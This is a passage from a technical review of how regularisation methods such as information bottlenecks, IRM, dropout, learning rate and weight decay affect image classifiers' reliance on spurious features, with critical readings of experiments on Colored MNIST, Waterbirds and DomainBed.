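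Adding training environments doesn't help if color doesn't match the label in less than 28% of the examples in each. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a related result for nonlinear models, showing that a classifier can come exponentially close to the best value of the IRM objective and still rely so heavily on spurious features that it does worse than chance on sufficiently different data.

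Sampling error can give an invariant feature a small penalty. If the digit disagrees with the label exactly 25% of the time in each of three environments, a predictor that uses only the digit has no penalty. If the measured rates are instead 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small errors for color, only a predictor that always outputs zero has exactly zero penalty. Because a spurious feature can have zero penalty, the penalty alone does not show whether a feature is invariant.

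*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) proposes a third measure, the variance of expected calibration error (ECE) across environments. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 out of 100 answers at 80% confidence are right. ECE sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. If a model's outputs relate to the label in the same way in every environment, answers at a given confidence are equally accurate in every environment. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore treat a low variance of ECE as a sign of invariance.

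The reverse inference needs more assumptions, including that the model is overconfident in every environment. Suppose a model judges only by the background and is always 85% confident. It is right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, so its ECE is 5 points in both and the variance is zero. A third environment, where the background is right only 10% of the time, exposes the problem, because the ECE there is 75 points. But if the same model gives the same answers with confidence just above 50%, its ECE is about 30, 40 and 40 points, and the variance across the three environments falls by a factor of about 50. (Neither case is in the paper, and both break its assumption of overconfidence.)

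This matters for the paper's main result, which favours compression. On three image benchmarks, with training stopped early so that the methods had similar accuracy in the unseen environment, the average variance of ECE was 9.4 for IB-IRM, 13.4 for ERM and 31.1 for IRMv1. Yoshida and Naganuma describe IB-IRM's average as the smallest, but IRM Game, another variant, averaged 9.2, and ERM had a lower variance than IB-IRM on one benchmark. They suggest that compression improves calibration by keeping the model from becoming overconfident, which could happen without any change in the features it uses. Their results on Colored MNIST are stronger evidence, because a larger bottleneck penalty also improved accuracy after the colour correlation reversed. That model also had the IRM penalty, so the improvement doesn't show what compression would do alone.

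### Changing the spurious feature

The most direct test of whether a model uses a feature is to edit only that feature and see whether the output changes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test pictures with mixed backgrounds and 94.0% on the same birds against plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds, and the backgrounds were lowering its accuracy.

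However, removing a feature isn't always neutral. In the two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the top digit with black. A handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies on the top half may classify a black top half as a 1. Removing a feature can also understate its effect. A network they tested, trained on ImageNet, was 92% accurate for objects on black and 86% accurate for objects on random backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds is the harsher test because the new background can be associated with a wrong class. Both edits are easy when birds are pasted onto backgrounds, but it is hard to change only the apparent sex of a person in a photograph.

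A related test uses images in which two features conflict, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, and counts how often the model classifies by each. An ordinary ImageNet network followed shape in 21.4% of these cases. A network that had also trained on images with altered textures, and then again on the originals, followed shape in 20.5% but was more accurate on ordinary, corrupted and redrawn images. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the second network had learned better shape features but that its last layer still relied more on texture. The score measures which feature a network uses when the two conflict, so it is weak evidence of what the network could do with a different last layer.

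Worst-group accuracy needs no edited images, only test examples from every combination of label and spurious feature. It measures the harm from a failed correlation, but a low value can have other causes. One of the Waterbirds networks trained only on birds against grey, so that training could not teach it a link between birds and backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on pictures with backgrounds was still only 75.2%, close to the 73.8% of a network trained with a 95% correlation. The unfamiliar backgrounds may have lowered the first network's accuracy.

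Worst-group accuracy is noisy because the worst group is often rare. It also tends to underestimate the true value because it is the lowest of several noisy results. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups and the test has 100 pictures per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%.

The weights of a linear model show how much it relies on each feature, as in the earlier result that color got 3.3 times the weight of the outline. To compare features fairly when their scales differ, we multiply each weight by the spread of its feature. If the input contains copies of the same feature, we add up their weights. In a deep network, the comparison covers only the last layer, and we must first work out which feature each unit represents.

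### Locating the damage in the network

The measures so far treat the representation as a single object, but noise can go into any layer of a network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measure how much each part of a network contributes to the harm from a spurious feature. They use the same pictures in a clean version, where the feature doesn't predict the label, and a skewed version, where it nearly always does. The skew comes from a small digit watermark in the corner (CIFAR-10), backgrounds that match the birds (Waterbirds), or a correlation between sex and hair color (CelebA).

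The harm is the increase in error on clean test pictures. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a strong watermark, error rose from 3.4% to 17.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov divide each network into six blocks, from input to output, and train mixed networks in which some blocks learn from clean pictures and others from skewed ones. Two comparisons then separate two kinds of harm:

- *Encoding* by the early blocks is the error of the fully skewed network minus the error when the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from skewed data. It measures how far the early blocks lead the later ones to use the spurious feature.
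- *Forgetting* by the early blocks is the error when they learn from skewed data and the later blocks from clean data, minus the error of the fully clean network. It measures how much of the invariant feature the later blocks can no longer recover.

Training details can change what a network learns, so a clean network and a mixed one train side by side from the same starting weights. The two networks share the clean blocks, while the mixed network's other blocks learn from skewed versions of the same pictures. The main experiments fine-tune four types of pretrained image network five times each.

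In the transformer example, training the first three blocks on clean data removed about 81% of the harm, even though the other three learned from skewed data. Most of the encoding on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds happened in the early and middle blocks. On CelebA, around 60% came from the fifth block, perhaps because a person's sex is a more abstract feature than a watermark.

When the skew was strongest, the last block accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across all three datasets and four networks. This block is a single linear layer, so the percentage is the share of the harm that disappears if only the last layer learns from clean data. The result is consistent with the view of Kirichenko and colleagues that most of the invariant information is still present just before the last layer, although 12% to 33% of the harm remains.

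The encoding results support the other remedy. When every block except the last was trained on clean data, training the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, and at most about 18% of the original harm on CelebA. A representation that doesn't emphasise the spurious feature can therefore limit the harm from a badly trained classifier. Bottleneck methods aim for such a representation, but these networks learned theirs from clean data, which isn't available to bottleneck methods.

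No single block accounted for all the harm. In the transformer, the six blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to 151%, because cleaning any one of several blocks would have prevented some of the same errors. Their separate contributions to forgetting added up to only 3%, because the other five blocks could almost fully compensate for one block trained on skewed data. A block's score therefore depends on the rest of the network.

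Dataset and architecture explained most of the variation in where encoding happened (84% in the paper's results section, 87% in its introduction). The strength of the skew and the choice of optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. Tsoy and Konstantinov then changed the training of individual blocks to test whether the two scores predicted which changes would help. They had some success with learning-rate changes and with freezing blocks, but not with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They didn't try dropout or a bottleneck, so the best layer for the noise is still unknown and probably differs between datasets.

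| Measure | Data needed | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance probe | Labels for the nuisance or spurious feature | A high score: the representation contains the feature |
| Probe within each class | The same, with every combination of label and feature | A high score: it contains more about the feature than the label implies |
| I(X;Z) | Inputs, and a model with its own noise | A limit on the total information kept, of whatever kind |
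| I(Y;D\|Z) | Environment labels and new examples | A clear gap: the representation's relation to the label varies |
| IRM gradient penalty | Environment labels | A clearly positive value: the output's scale is wrong in some environment |
| Variance of ECE | Environment labels, including a shifted environment | A high value: the model's confidence is less reliable in some environments |
| Editing the spurious feature | Pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature | A change in output: the model uses the feature |
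| Worst-group accuracy | Test labels for both the class and the spurious feature | Performance on the hardest combination, whatever the cause |
| Relative weight | A linear model with known features on a common scale | How much that model relies on each feature |
| Encoding and forgetting | Clean and skewed versions of the same data | Which blocks would do less harm if they learned from clean data |

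## Controlled experiments with planted nuisances and spurious features

When experimenters add a feature to the data themselves, they know whether it is a nuisance, a spurious feature or an invariant one, so they can check directly whether a trained network behaves as the theory predicts. But the results depend heavily on training details, and two papers can report very different accuracies for the same method on the same images.

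### Planted nuisances

Achille and Soatto tested information dropout on two image sets with planted nuisances. One of them, Cluttered MNIST, described earlier, shows a single digit among distracting fragments. At small β, the network passed on information about both the digit and the fragments. At larger β, it discarded the fragments, but only in layers whose units each receive input from enough of the picture to distinguish a fragment from a digit. The evidence is the same maps that located the digit. Achille and Soatto also report better performance on new pictures, but don't give the error rate for each β.

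The second set, Occluded CIFAR, has a handwritten digit over each photograph. As β rose, the probe got worse at identifying the digit, and the network made fewer errors on the photographs. The paper plots both trends but doesn't list the numbers. Achille and Soatto also found, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, that too much compression can hurt. The test error of a network with only a quarter of its usual filters first fell as β rose, then increased sharply once too little information got through.

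These results agree with the bound on nuisances, but they don't test spurious features, because the planted digit is unrelated to the label and the test pictures have the same kind of digits as the training pictures. If the digits are placed at random, a set of 50,000 pictures with ten digits and ten labels will still have a slight chance correlation, worth about 0.001 bits on average, but a network can gain almost nothing from it. A network could use the exact strokes of a digit to memorise the label of one training picture, and Achille and Soatto attribute the improvement on the main task to less overfitting.

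A nuisance can also cause errors if it takes new values at test time. Li and colleagues added a vertical line to one color channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, regardless of the label. They trained networks with the line's brightness set to −4 or 0 on their scale, then tested them at settings from −4 to 4. Accuracy fell as the brightness moved away from the training values, but their method, IIB, did better than the alternatives. IIB combines a noisy bottleneck with a penalty on differences between environments. They call the line a spurious feature, although it is a nuisance in the sense used here. The bound on nuisances doesn't guarantee this result, because a representation may carry no information about whether the brightness is −4 or 0 and still change when the brightness is 4.

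### A linear test with cows and camels

The simplest experiments on spurious features use linear models and artificial data. Ahuja and colleagues used three such problems, called the linear unit tests. One of them, Example 2, is a numerical version of the cow and camel story. The animal's own features fully determine the label, and the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in three training environments.

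Those features are a hundred times smaller than the background's, so plain gradient descent learns to use the background much earlier. The updates to a weight and the weight's effect on the output are both proportional to the size of its feature, so a feature one hundredth as large gains influence 10,000 times more slowly.

At test time, the background no longer predicts the animal. In the rotated version, a random rotation mixes the animal and background features. Ahuja and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method, chose among them using data from the training environments, and averaged the results over 50 generated datasets. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" on data with shuffled spurious features. The table gives error rates.

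| Test | Training environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, rotated | 3 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, rotated | 6 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

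In Example 2, IB-ERM makes almost no errors, while ERM and IRM do little better than guessing. This is the clearest success for compression against a planted spurious feature, and it required no information about the test data. IB-ERM penalises the variance of the model's output rather than its weights, so it doesn't discourage large weights on small features.

IB-IRM is less reliable. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that it benefits from compression in this example, but that is true only with three environments. With six, its error rate is 0.43, which weakens the case for IB-IRM as the safe choice. Its objective reduces to IB-ERM's when the IRM penalty has zero weight, so the failure must come from the choice of weights or from training. Data from the training environments gives little guidance for choosing the weights, because a model that follows the background already gets about 97% of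 those cases right. IB-IRM also has two penalty weights to set with the same 20 tries.

In Example 3, the invariant features are only partially informative. They differ slightly between the two classes, in the same way in every environment. The spurious features differ more between the classes, but in a random direction in each environment. With three environments, every method except the oracle performs close to chance. With six, IRM has the lowest error and compression alone helps a little, but the results vary so much between datasets (standard deviation about 0.2) that this small gain is uncertain.

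The remaining problem, Example 1, is a regression in which the label influences the spurious features. With three environments, the mean squared error was 13.4 for ERM, 13.0 for IB-ERM, 11.2 for IRM, 11.7 for IB-IRM and 10.4 for the oracle. Compression made little difference, as we would expect from the earlier calculation for squared error.

### Colored digits with and without label noise

Ahuja and colleagues also trained neural networks on two sets of colored digits. The first, CS-CMNIST (for "covariate shift"), has ten classes, one for each digit, and a color associated with each class. In one training environment, every digit has its associated color. In the other, 10% of the digits get a random color. At test time, every digit gets a random color. About 1,800 of the 40,000 training pictures have a color that doesn't match the digit. Color provides about 2.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to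 identify the digit, compared with the 0.001 bits available by chance in Occluded CIFAR. A model that used only color would be right 95.5% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

The second set, AC-CMNIST (AC stands for anti-causal), is the original two-class version from the IRM paper, in which the experimenter flips a quarter of the labels. Color does not match the label in 20% of pictures in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test. In the test, a model that used only the outline would be right 75% of the time, one that guessed 50%, and one that used only color 10%.

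The table gives test accuracy. For the two-class set, it gives separate results for penalty weights that Ahuja and colleagues chose using data from the test distribution and weights they chose using data from the training environments.

| Method | Ten digits, no label noise | Two classes, tuned on test-like data | Two classes, tuned on training-like data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
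| IB-ERM | 71.8% | 50.2% | 17.7% |
| IRM | 61.5% | 67.0% | 16.5% |
| IB-IRM | 71.8% | 67.7% | 18.4% |
| Oracle | 99.0% | 70.4% | not given |

On the ten-digit set, compression raised accuracy by 11.5 points, about 30% of the gap between ERM and the oracle. It made no difference whether the tuning used training-like or test-like data. The invariant feature is fully informative in this set, so the gain is in the direction the theorems predict. However, the theorems guarantee complete success under their conditions, and the network remained 27 points below the oracle. The theorems cover linear models with a penalty on the output, whereas Ahuja and colleagues found it much more effective to penalise the layer before the output.

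With IB-ERM, accuracy on the two-class set rose from 16.8% to 50.2%, but a network that gave every picture the same answer would score 50%. The standard deviation over thirty runs was only about half a point, which is also consistent with a network that had stopped responding to the picture. Tuning could well have chosen such a network, because guessing is more accurate than following color when color is usually wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that compression made the network use the outline. IRM reached 67.0%, which a network can't do without using the outline.

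That success also depends on how the experimenters chose the penalty weights. They compared 25 settings on 2,500 pictures from the test distribution, which would not be available to someone preparing for an unknown shift. They acknowledge this as a limitation of all current approaches to this dataset. When they used training-like data instead, every method scored between 16% and 19%, even when they set aside more pictures for tuning. In the training environments, color gives the right label 85% of the time and the outline 75%, so a network that switches from color to outline scores lower on such data. The ten-digit set doesn't have this problem because its outlines always give the right label.

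Adding compression to IRM made little difference in this experiment but more in Yoshida and Naganuma's, so its effect may depend on the training setup.

### Conflicting results on the same digits

Li and colleagues compared IIB with the same four methods on the ten-digit set and on a second set, Cross-Lines. They measured validation accuracy on pictures held out from the training data and test accuracy on the shifted data.

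| Method | Digits, validation | Digits, test | Cross-Lines, validation | Cross-Lines, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.4% | 11.2% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| IRM | 97.6% | 58.0% | 63.8% | 42.7% |
| IB-ERM | 97.6% | 58.5% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| IB-IRM | 97.5% | 71.8% | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| IIB, compression only | 93.0% | 69.5% | 80.0% | 69.5% |
| IIB, environment term only | 92.4% | 66.9% | 78.5% | 66.9% |
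| IIB, complete | 98.1% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 71.0% |

The compression-only row should be the most useful. Without the environment term, IIB has the same loss as VIB, so this row tests the effect of injected noise. IB-ERM only penalises variance. An increase from 11.2% to 69.5% on the digits would be strong evidence that noise can make a network rely less on a spurious feature.

But each partial version of IIB has the same test accuracy on both datasets. It is 69.52% with a spread of 0.80 for compression only, and 66.93% with a spread of 0.33 for the environment term only. The digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs are different tasks, and their validation accuracies differ by about 13 points. Both pairs are very unlikely to match to two decimal places by coincidence. At least one of the tables probably contains the wrong numbers, and the paper gives no way to tell which.

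The figures for ERM also conflict with the earlier paper, which reported 60.3% on the ten-digit set rather than 11.2%. The lower figure is plausible, because judging by color alone would give 95.5% in validation and 10% in the test, and the ERM network came very close to both. It seems to have learned almost nothing but color, whereas the earlier network had learned a good deal about shape. The two groups probably trained their networks differently. The estimated benefit of IB-ERM over ERM is therefore 11.5 points in the earlier paper and 47.3 in the later one.

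The IB-IRM figure, 71.79% with a spread of 0.70, exactly matches the one in the earlier paper, but the ERM and IB-ERM figures don't. The simplest explanation is that Li and colleagues copied the IB-IRM result from that paper. If they did, it comes from a setup in which even ERM scored 60%, and it isn't comparable with the rest of their column. In any case, the complete IIB beat it by only 2.4 points, with a spread of 4.8.

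In Cross-Lines, each CIFAR-10 picture has four colored lines drawn across it. Each class has its own pattern of lines, which appears on about half of its pictures. The rest have patterns that belong to other classes. The test pictures have no lines. IB-ERM did 4.1 points better than ERM on the test pictures and 6.2 points worse in validation. We would expect this if IB-ERM relied less on the lines, which help prediction only on data that resembles the training set.

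However, the networks were never trained on a picture without lines, so part of the drop at test time may come from unfamiliar pictures rather than from a broken correlation. A network trained with randomly assigned lines would separate the two causes, but the comparison doesn't include one. IRM also had trouble learning the task before the shift, reaching only 63.8% in validation, which is another explanation for its low scores.

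### Dropout and reliance on single units

None of these experiments tests whether more dropout leads to less reliance on a planted spurious feature. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied the related question of whether dropout stops a network from depending on a few of its units. A single direction is the output of one unit or a fixed combination of several units' outputs. They measured a network's dependence on single directions by setting more and more units to zero, in random order, and recording how quickly accuracy on the training data fell.

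Small networks were trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with the correct labels and others with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. All of them lost little accuracy until the proportion of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the memorising networks soon began to fail. The networks with correct labels were far more robust, and about equally so at all three dropout rates.

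Morcos and colleagues had predicted this pattern. A network can protect memorised information from dropout by copying it to several units, but making more copies than the dropout rate requires brings no further benefit. In the earlier linear example with ten copies of a spurious feature, this kind of redundancy worsened the model's behaviour after a shift.

Robustness to removing units doesn't show which features a network relies on. A network could store color in hundreds of units, keep its accuracy when most of them are removed, and still classify every digit by its color. Among 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various settings, this robustness had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy, but the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures.

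The experiment in *Continual Feature Selection* is closer to a direct test, and it found no improvement from dropout. But it applied dropout only at the input to the last layer, so the result may not hold for noise placed earlier in a network.

### Learning rate as a rival explanation

Ordinary training settings can also change how much a network relies on a spurious feature. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They planted spurious features in several image sets, including a ten-class Colored MNIST in which 2.5% of the training images have a conflicting color. In another set, Double MNIST, each image has two digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and the right digit is brighter and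 usually matches the label.

Larger learning rates gave better accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature was independent of the label. On Colored MNIST, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a plain network without convolutions, 23 for an 18-layer image network and 31 for a 50-layer one. The last two gaps exceed the 11.5 points that Ahuja and colleagues gained from compression, although the datasets and networks differ. Barsbey and colleagues recommend a large learning rate as a baseline for any new method. Training details such as the learning rate may also help explain why ERM scored 60% in one paper and 11% in another.

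They explain that early in training the network classifies pictures by color, the spurious feature, and so misclassifies the few pictures whose color points to the wrong class. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it soon becomes very confident in its mistakes. The loss then comes mostly from those few pictures, and training has to correct the mistakes.

A small calculation (not in the paper) shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes two classes, colors that conflict with the class in 2.5% of pictures, and a network that always predicts the class that the color indicates. If the logit (the network's output before conversion to a probability) has size 1, the loss is 1.31 for each conflicting picture and 0.31 for each of the others, so the conflicting pictures' share of the total loss is about 10%. If the logit has size 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, and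 the share is about 95%. Barsbey and colleagues found that the largest share reached during training correlated very strongly with accuracy on the balanced test data.

Compression through a variance penalty discourages large outputs, so it might weaken the effect that makes a network correct these mistakes. However, Barsbey and colleagues found that combining a large learning rate with a penalty on the weights could improve results further. They also compared the learning rate with batch size, momentum, two weight penalties, a loss that emphasises difficult examples, and a method that looks for flat regions of the loss. The learning rate did as well as these or better on their combined criteria, but the comparison did not include dropout or an information bottleneck.

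In the paper's title, "compressibility" mainly means that one can remove many units from the trained network without losing much accuracy. This is different from a low I(X;Z), since a network with only a few useful units can still pass on the color of every digit. Larger learning rates also reduced the number of active units, but only at rates higher than those at which accuracy began to improve. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that having fewer active units is probably a side effect rather than the cause of the better accuracy.

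### A sweep of weight decay

Weight decay is closer to dropout, because in a linear model it amounts to the ridge penalty discussed earlier. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, a company preprint, argue that moderate weight decay makes a network abandon a spurious feature it first relied on. They reason that solutions based on spurious features need larger weights, so steadily shrinking the weights eventually favors the invariant features. If the decay is too weak, the network keeps the spurious feature, and if it is too strong, the network can't learn the task.

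The paper states this assumption inconsistently. In its formal definition, solutions based on spurious features have larger weights, but a later remark says networks find these solutions first because their weights are smaller.

In the main experiment, each class of CIFAR-10 has a border color, which appears on 95% of its training pictures. Truong and Truong then test the network on clean pictures without borders. The caption to their main figure puts the best clean accuracy at intermediate strengths of weight decay, at about 58%. The accuracies in the text contradict this:

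| Weight decay | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak (0.001–0.01) | 58–69% |
| Intermediate (0.05–0.3) | 55–58% |
| Strong (0.5–1.0) | 26–44% |

According to these figures, the small network did best with *weak* weight decay, where the theory predicts it should keep relying on the border.

A larger network does show the predicted peak. With weight decay of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, an 18-layer network had clean accuracies of 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5%. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples, the figures were 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. Four runs of the small network at a single setting had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the peak with batch normalisation could be partly chance, though the larger peak without it is harder to attribute to chance.

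Smaller weights weren't enough by themselves to give high clean accuracy. Batch normalisation and a similar method, group normalisation, reduced the overall size of the weights by almost the same amount, 66% and 67% from its peak. But clean accuracy was 78.1% with batch normalisation and only 50.5% with group normalisation. The reduction in total weight therefore doesn't show which feature the network has dropped.

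The strength of the correlation had a much larger effect than any regulariser in this study. With weight decay fixed at 0.1, the small network's clean accuracy was 78.2% when the border matched the class in half the pictures, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2% at 100%. The last figure is chance level for ten classes, so weight decay didn't help when the border always matched the class.

Truong and Truong didn't test dropout. Their theory covers only the penalty on squared weights, so they mention that dropout might change what a network relies on through a different mechanism.

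They also tried weight decay on two standard image sets and found no benefit. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength. They attribute this to the background, whose texture affects the network at every level. But the ordinarily trained network that Kirichenko and colleagues used reached 74.9% worst-group accuracy, so this small network may never have learned to recognise the birds. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as weight decay increased. Even with weak weight decay, average accuracy was only about two points higher than worst-group accuracy, so the spurious feature was causing little harm for a regulariser to remove.

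## Tests on natural shifts in images

To test natural shifts, researchers collect photographs of the same kinds of object from several sources, such as four wildlife cameras, and test a network on a source it hasn't seen. Nobody has deliberately added a spurious feature to these photographs, so nobody knows exactly what changes between training and testing. The gains from regularisation are usually much smaller than with colored digits, often only one or two percentage points, so small differences in how researchers run a comparison can determine the result.

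### How DomainBed compares methods

The usual testbed is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It covers seven image sets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST contain altered digits, and each environment in Rotated MNIST uses a different rotation angle. VLCS combines four older collections of photographs. PACS has art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven classes, and Office-Home and DomainNet also show objects in several styles. Terra Incognita, from Beery and colleagues, has images of wild animals at four camera locations.

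For each set, the experimenters hide each environment in turn, train on the others and measure accuracy on the hidden one, then average the results. They try each method with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and run the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Except on the digits, every method starts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet.

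Someone then has to choose among the 20 trained versions without looking at the hidden environment. DomainBed implements three rules:

- *Training-environment validation* sets aside a fifth of the pictures from each training environment and picks the version with the highest accuracy on them.
- *Leave-one-environment-out* hides each training environment in turn, picks the settings that do best on the hidden ones, and retrains on all of them.
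- *The oracle* picks the version with the highest accuracy on pictures from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard this as a valid benchmark, but include it to see how much better the choice could be.

If the training countries have grassy fields, the first rule favors a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them. The second rule might reject that network, but only if the training environments differ from one another in the way the test environment differs from them. The effect is large on Colored MNIST.

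| Rule for choosing | ERM, average of seven sets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Under the first rule, all nine methods in the original release scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST. IRM has a large advantage only under the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

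No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. With training-environment validation, ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to the larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, color changes and similar alterations of the training images) and careful tuning. The release didn't include a bottleneck method, but it set the standard for later ones.

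The ERM baseline in DomainBed also includes dropout. Each run of every method draws a dropout rate of 0, 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, and ResNet-50 applies the dropout just before its final layer. Among 20 runs, several will almost certainly use a rate of 0.5. A method that beats ERM has therefore beaten ERM with optional dropout. The results tables don't separate the runs by dropout rate, so they don't show how much dropout itself contributes.

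It is also unclear how much these datasets test reliance on spurious features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably carries no information about the true relation between image and label. If sketches and photographs show the same mix of animals, style is a nuisance, and the difficulty is that the test images have a new style. Style or scenery becomes a spurious feature when the mix differs. For example, if one camera photographs mostly deer, the bushes in front of it predict deer. Most natural datasets probably contain both nuisance and spurious features, and average accuracy doesn't separate their effects.

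### Bottleneck penalties on photographs

Li and colleagues tested IIB, their combination of a noisy bottleneck and a penalty on differences between environments, on all seven sets, using the leave-one-environment-out rule. Their comparison includes Huang and colleagues' RSC, which works like a targeted form of dropout. During training, RSC suppresses the activations that contribute most to the prediction, so the network has to learn to predict from other features. The first column of figures below comes from the DomainBed paper and the others from Li and colleagues.

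| Dataset | ERM (DomainBed) | ERM | RSC | IIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 34.2% | 36.7% | 36.5% | 39.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| VLCS | 76.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| PACS | 83.3% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Office-Home | 67.3% | 65.7% | 65.8% | 68.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.2% | 41.4% | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| DomainNet | 40.8% | 40.6% | 38.9% | 41.5% |
| Average | 63.8% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

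IIB has the highest average of the 14 methods compared. The next best, a method that trains on simulated shifts between the training environments, averaged 64.0%. Nearly all of IIB's lead over ERM comes from Colored MNIST, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. On the other four datasets, the two methods are within a percentage point.

The lead on Terra Incognita depends on an unusually weak baseline. ERM scored 41.4% in this comparison but 46.2% in the DomainBed paper under the same rule, slightly above IIB. Averaged over the five sets that aren't digits, IIB leads by 1.8 points over the ERM figures from its own paper and by 0.5 points over those from DomainBed. Results for other methods differ even more between runs. MMD, for example, averages 64.7% in the DomainBed paper and 60.7% in the later comparison, mainly because its accuracy collapsed on DomainNet. Even for ERM, *SAND-mask* (2021) reports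 an average of 66.6% under training-environment validation, compared with 67.0% in the first release, and results on single sets differ by about a point. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence unless the same people run all the methods together several times, and even then it may not carry over to the next comparison.

Li and colleagues suggest that compression removes spurious noise better in large datasets, while in small ones this noise may still be a useful shortcut. Their explanation doesn't fit the dataset sizes in DomainBed, where PACS has 9,991 images and each digit set has 70,000, yet they count PACS among the larger sets and the digits among the smaller ones. The table also has no row for IIB without its environment penalty or without its bottleneck, so it doesn't show which of the two helped.

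A side experiment by Li and colleagues shows how narrow the useful range of β can be. On Rotated MNIST, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001, the two ends of the range they searched, reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%. At the higher β, the network had evidently lost much of the information that identifies the digit, along with the digit's angle, which is a nuisance that a bottleneck should be good at removing.

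In a comparison run by a team other than the one that proposed RSC, the method scored half a point below ERM on average and fell behind most on Terra Incognita and DomainNet. RSC should help if the strongest evidence in training is spurious, but it has no means of detecting this and will also suppress useful evidence, such as an animal's shape.

Larger gains come from IB-ERM, which penalises the variance of the representation. Ahuja and colleagues report 56.4% accuracy for IB-ERM and 49.8% for ERM on Terra Incognita, and 31.7% and 22.7% on a test built from COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects. They treat the invariant features as fully informative in both sets because the labellers presumably didn't need the background. That is plausible for clear daylight photographs, but less so for night-time pictures in which the animal is a blur at the edge of the frame.

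The COCO result is the stronger of the two. The gain is nine points, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points for ERM and 2.4 for IB-ERM. Adding compression to IRM also raised its accuracy from 18.5% to 25.1%, though IRM alone varied by ten points between runs. On Terra Incognita, ERM had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the gain of 6.6 is less certain. IRM reached 54.6% there without compression and 54.1% with it. The theory predicts that IRM will fail along with ERM when the invariant features are fully informative, so something other than the mechanism in the theorems may have improved all three methods on this set.

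These figures can't be compared directly with IIB's 45.8% on the same cameras. In DomainBed, ERM's accuracy ranged from 37.6% to 57.9% depending on which location the experimenters held out, a spread about three times the gain from compression.

### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Another kind of test changes the image quality but keeps the objects and scenes the same. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as blur and noise, to the ImageNet test pictures, each at five strengths. Every class gets the same corruptions, so the corruptions are nuisances that take new values rather than spurious features.

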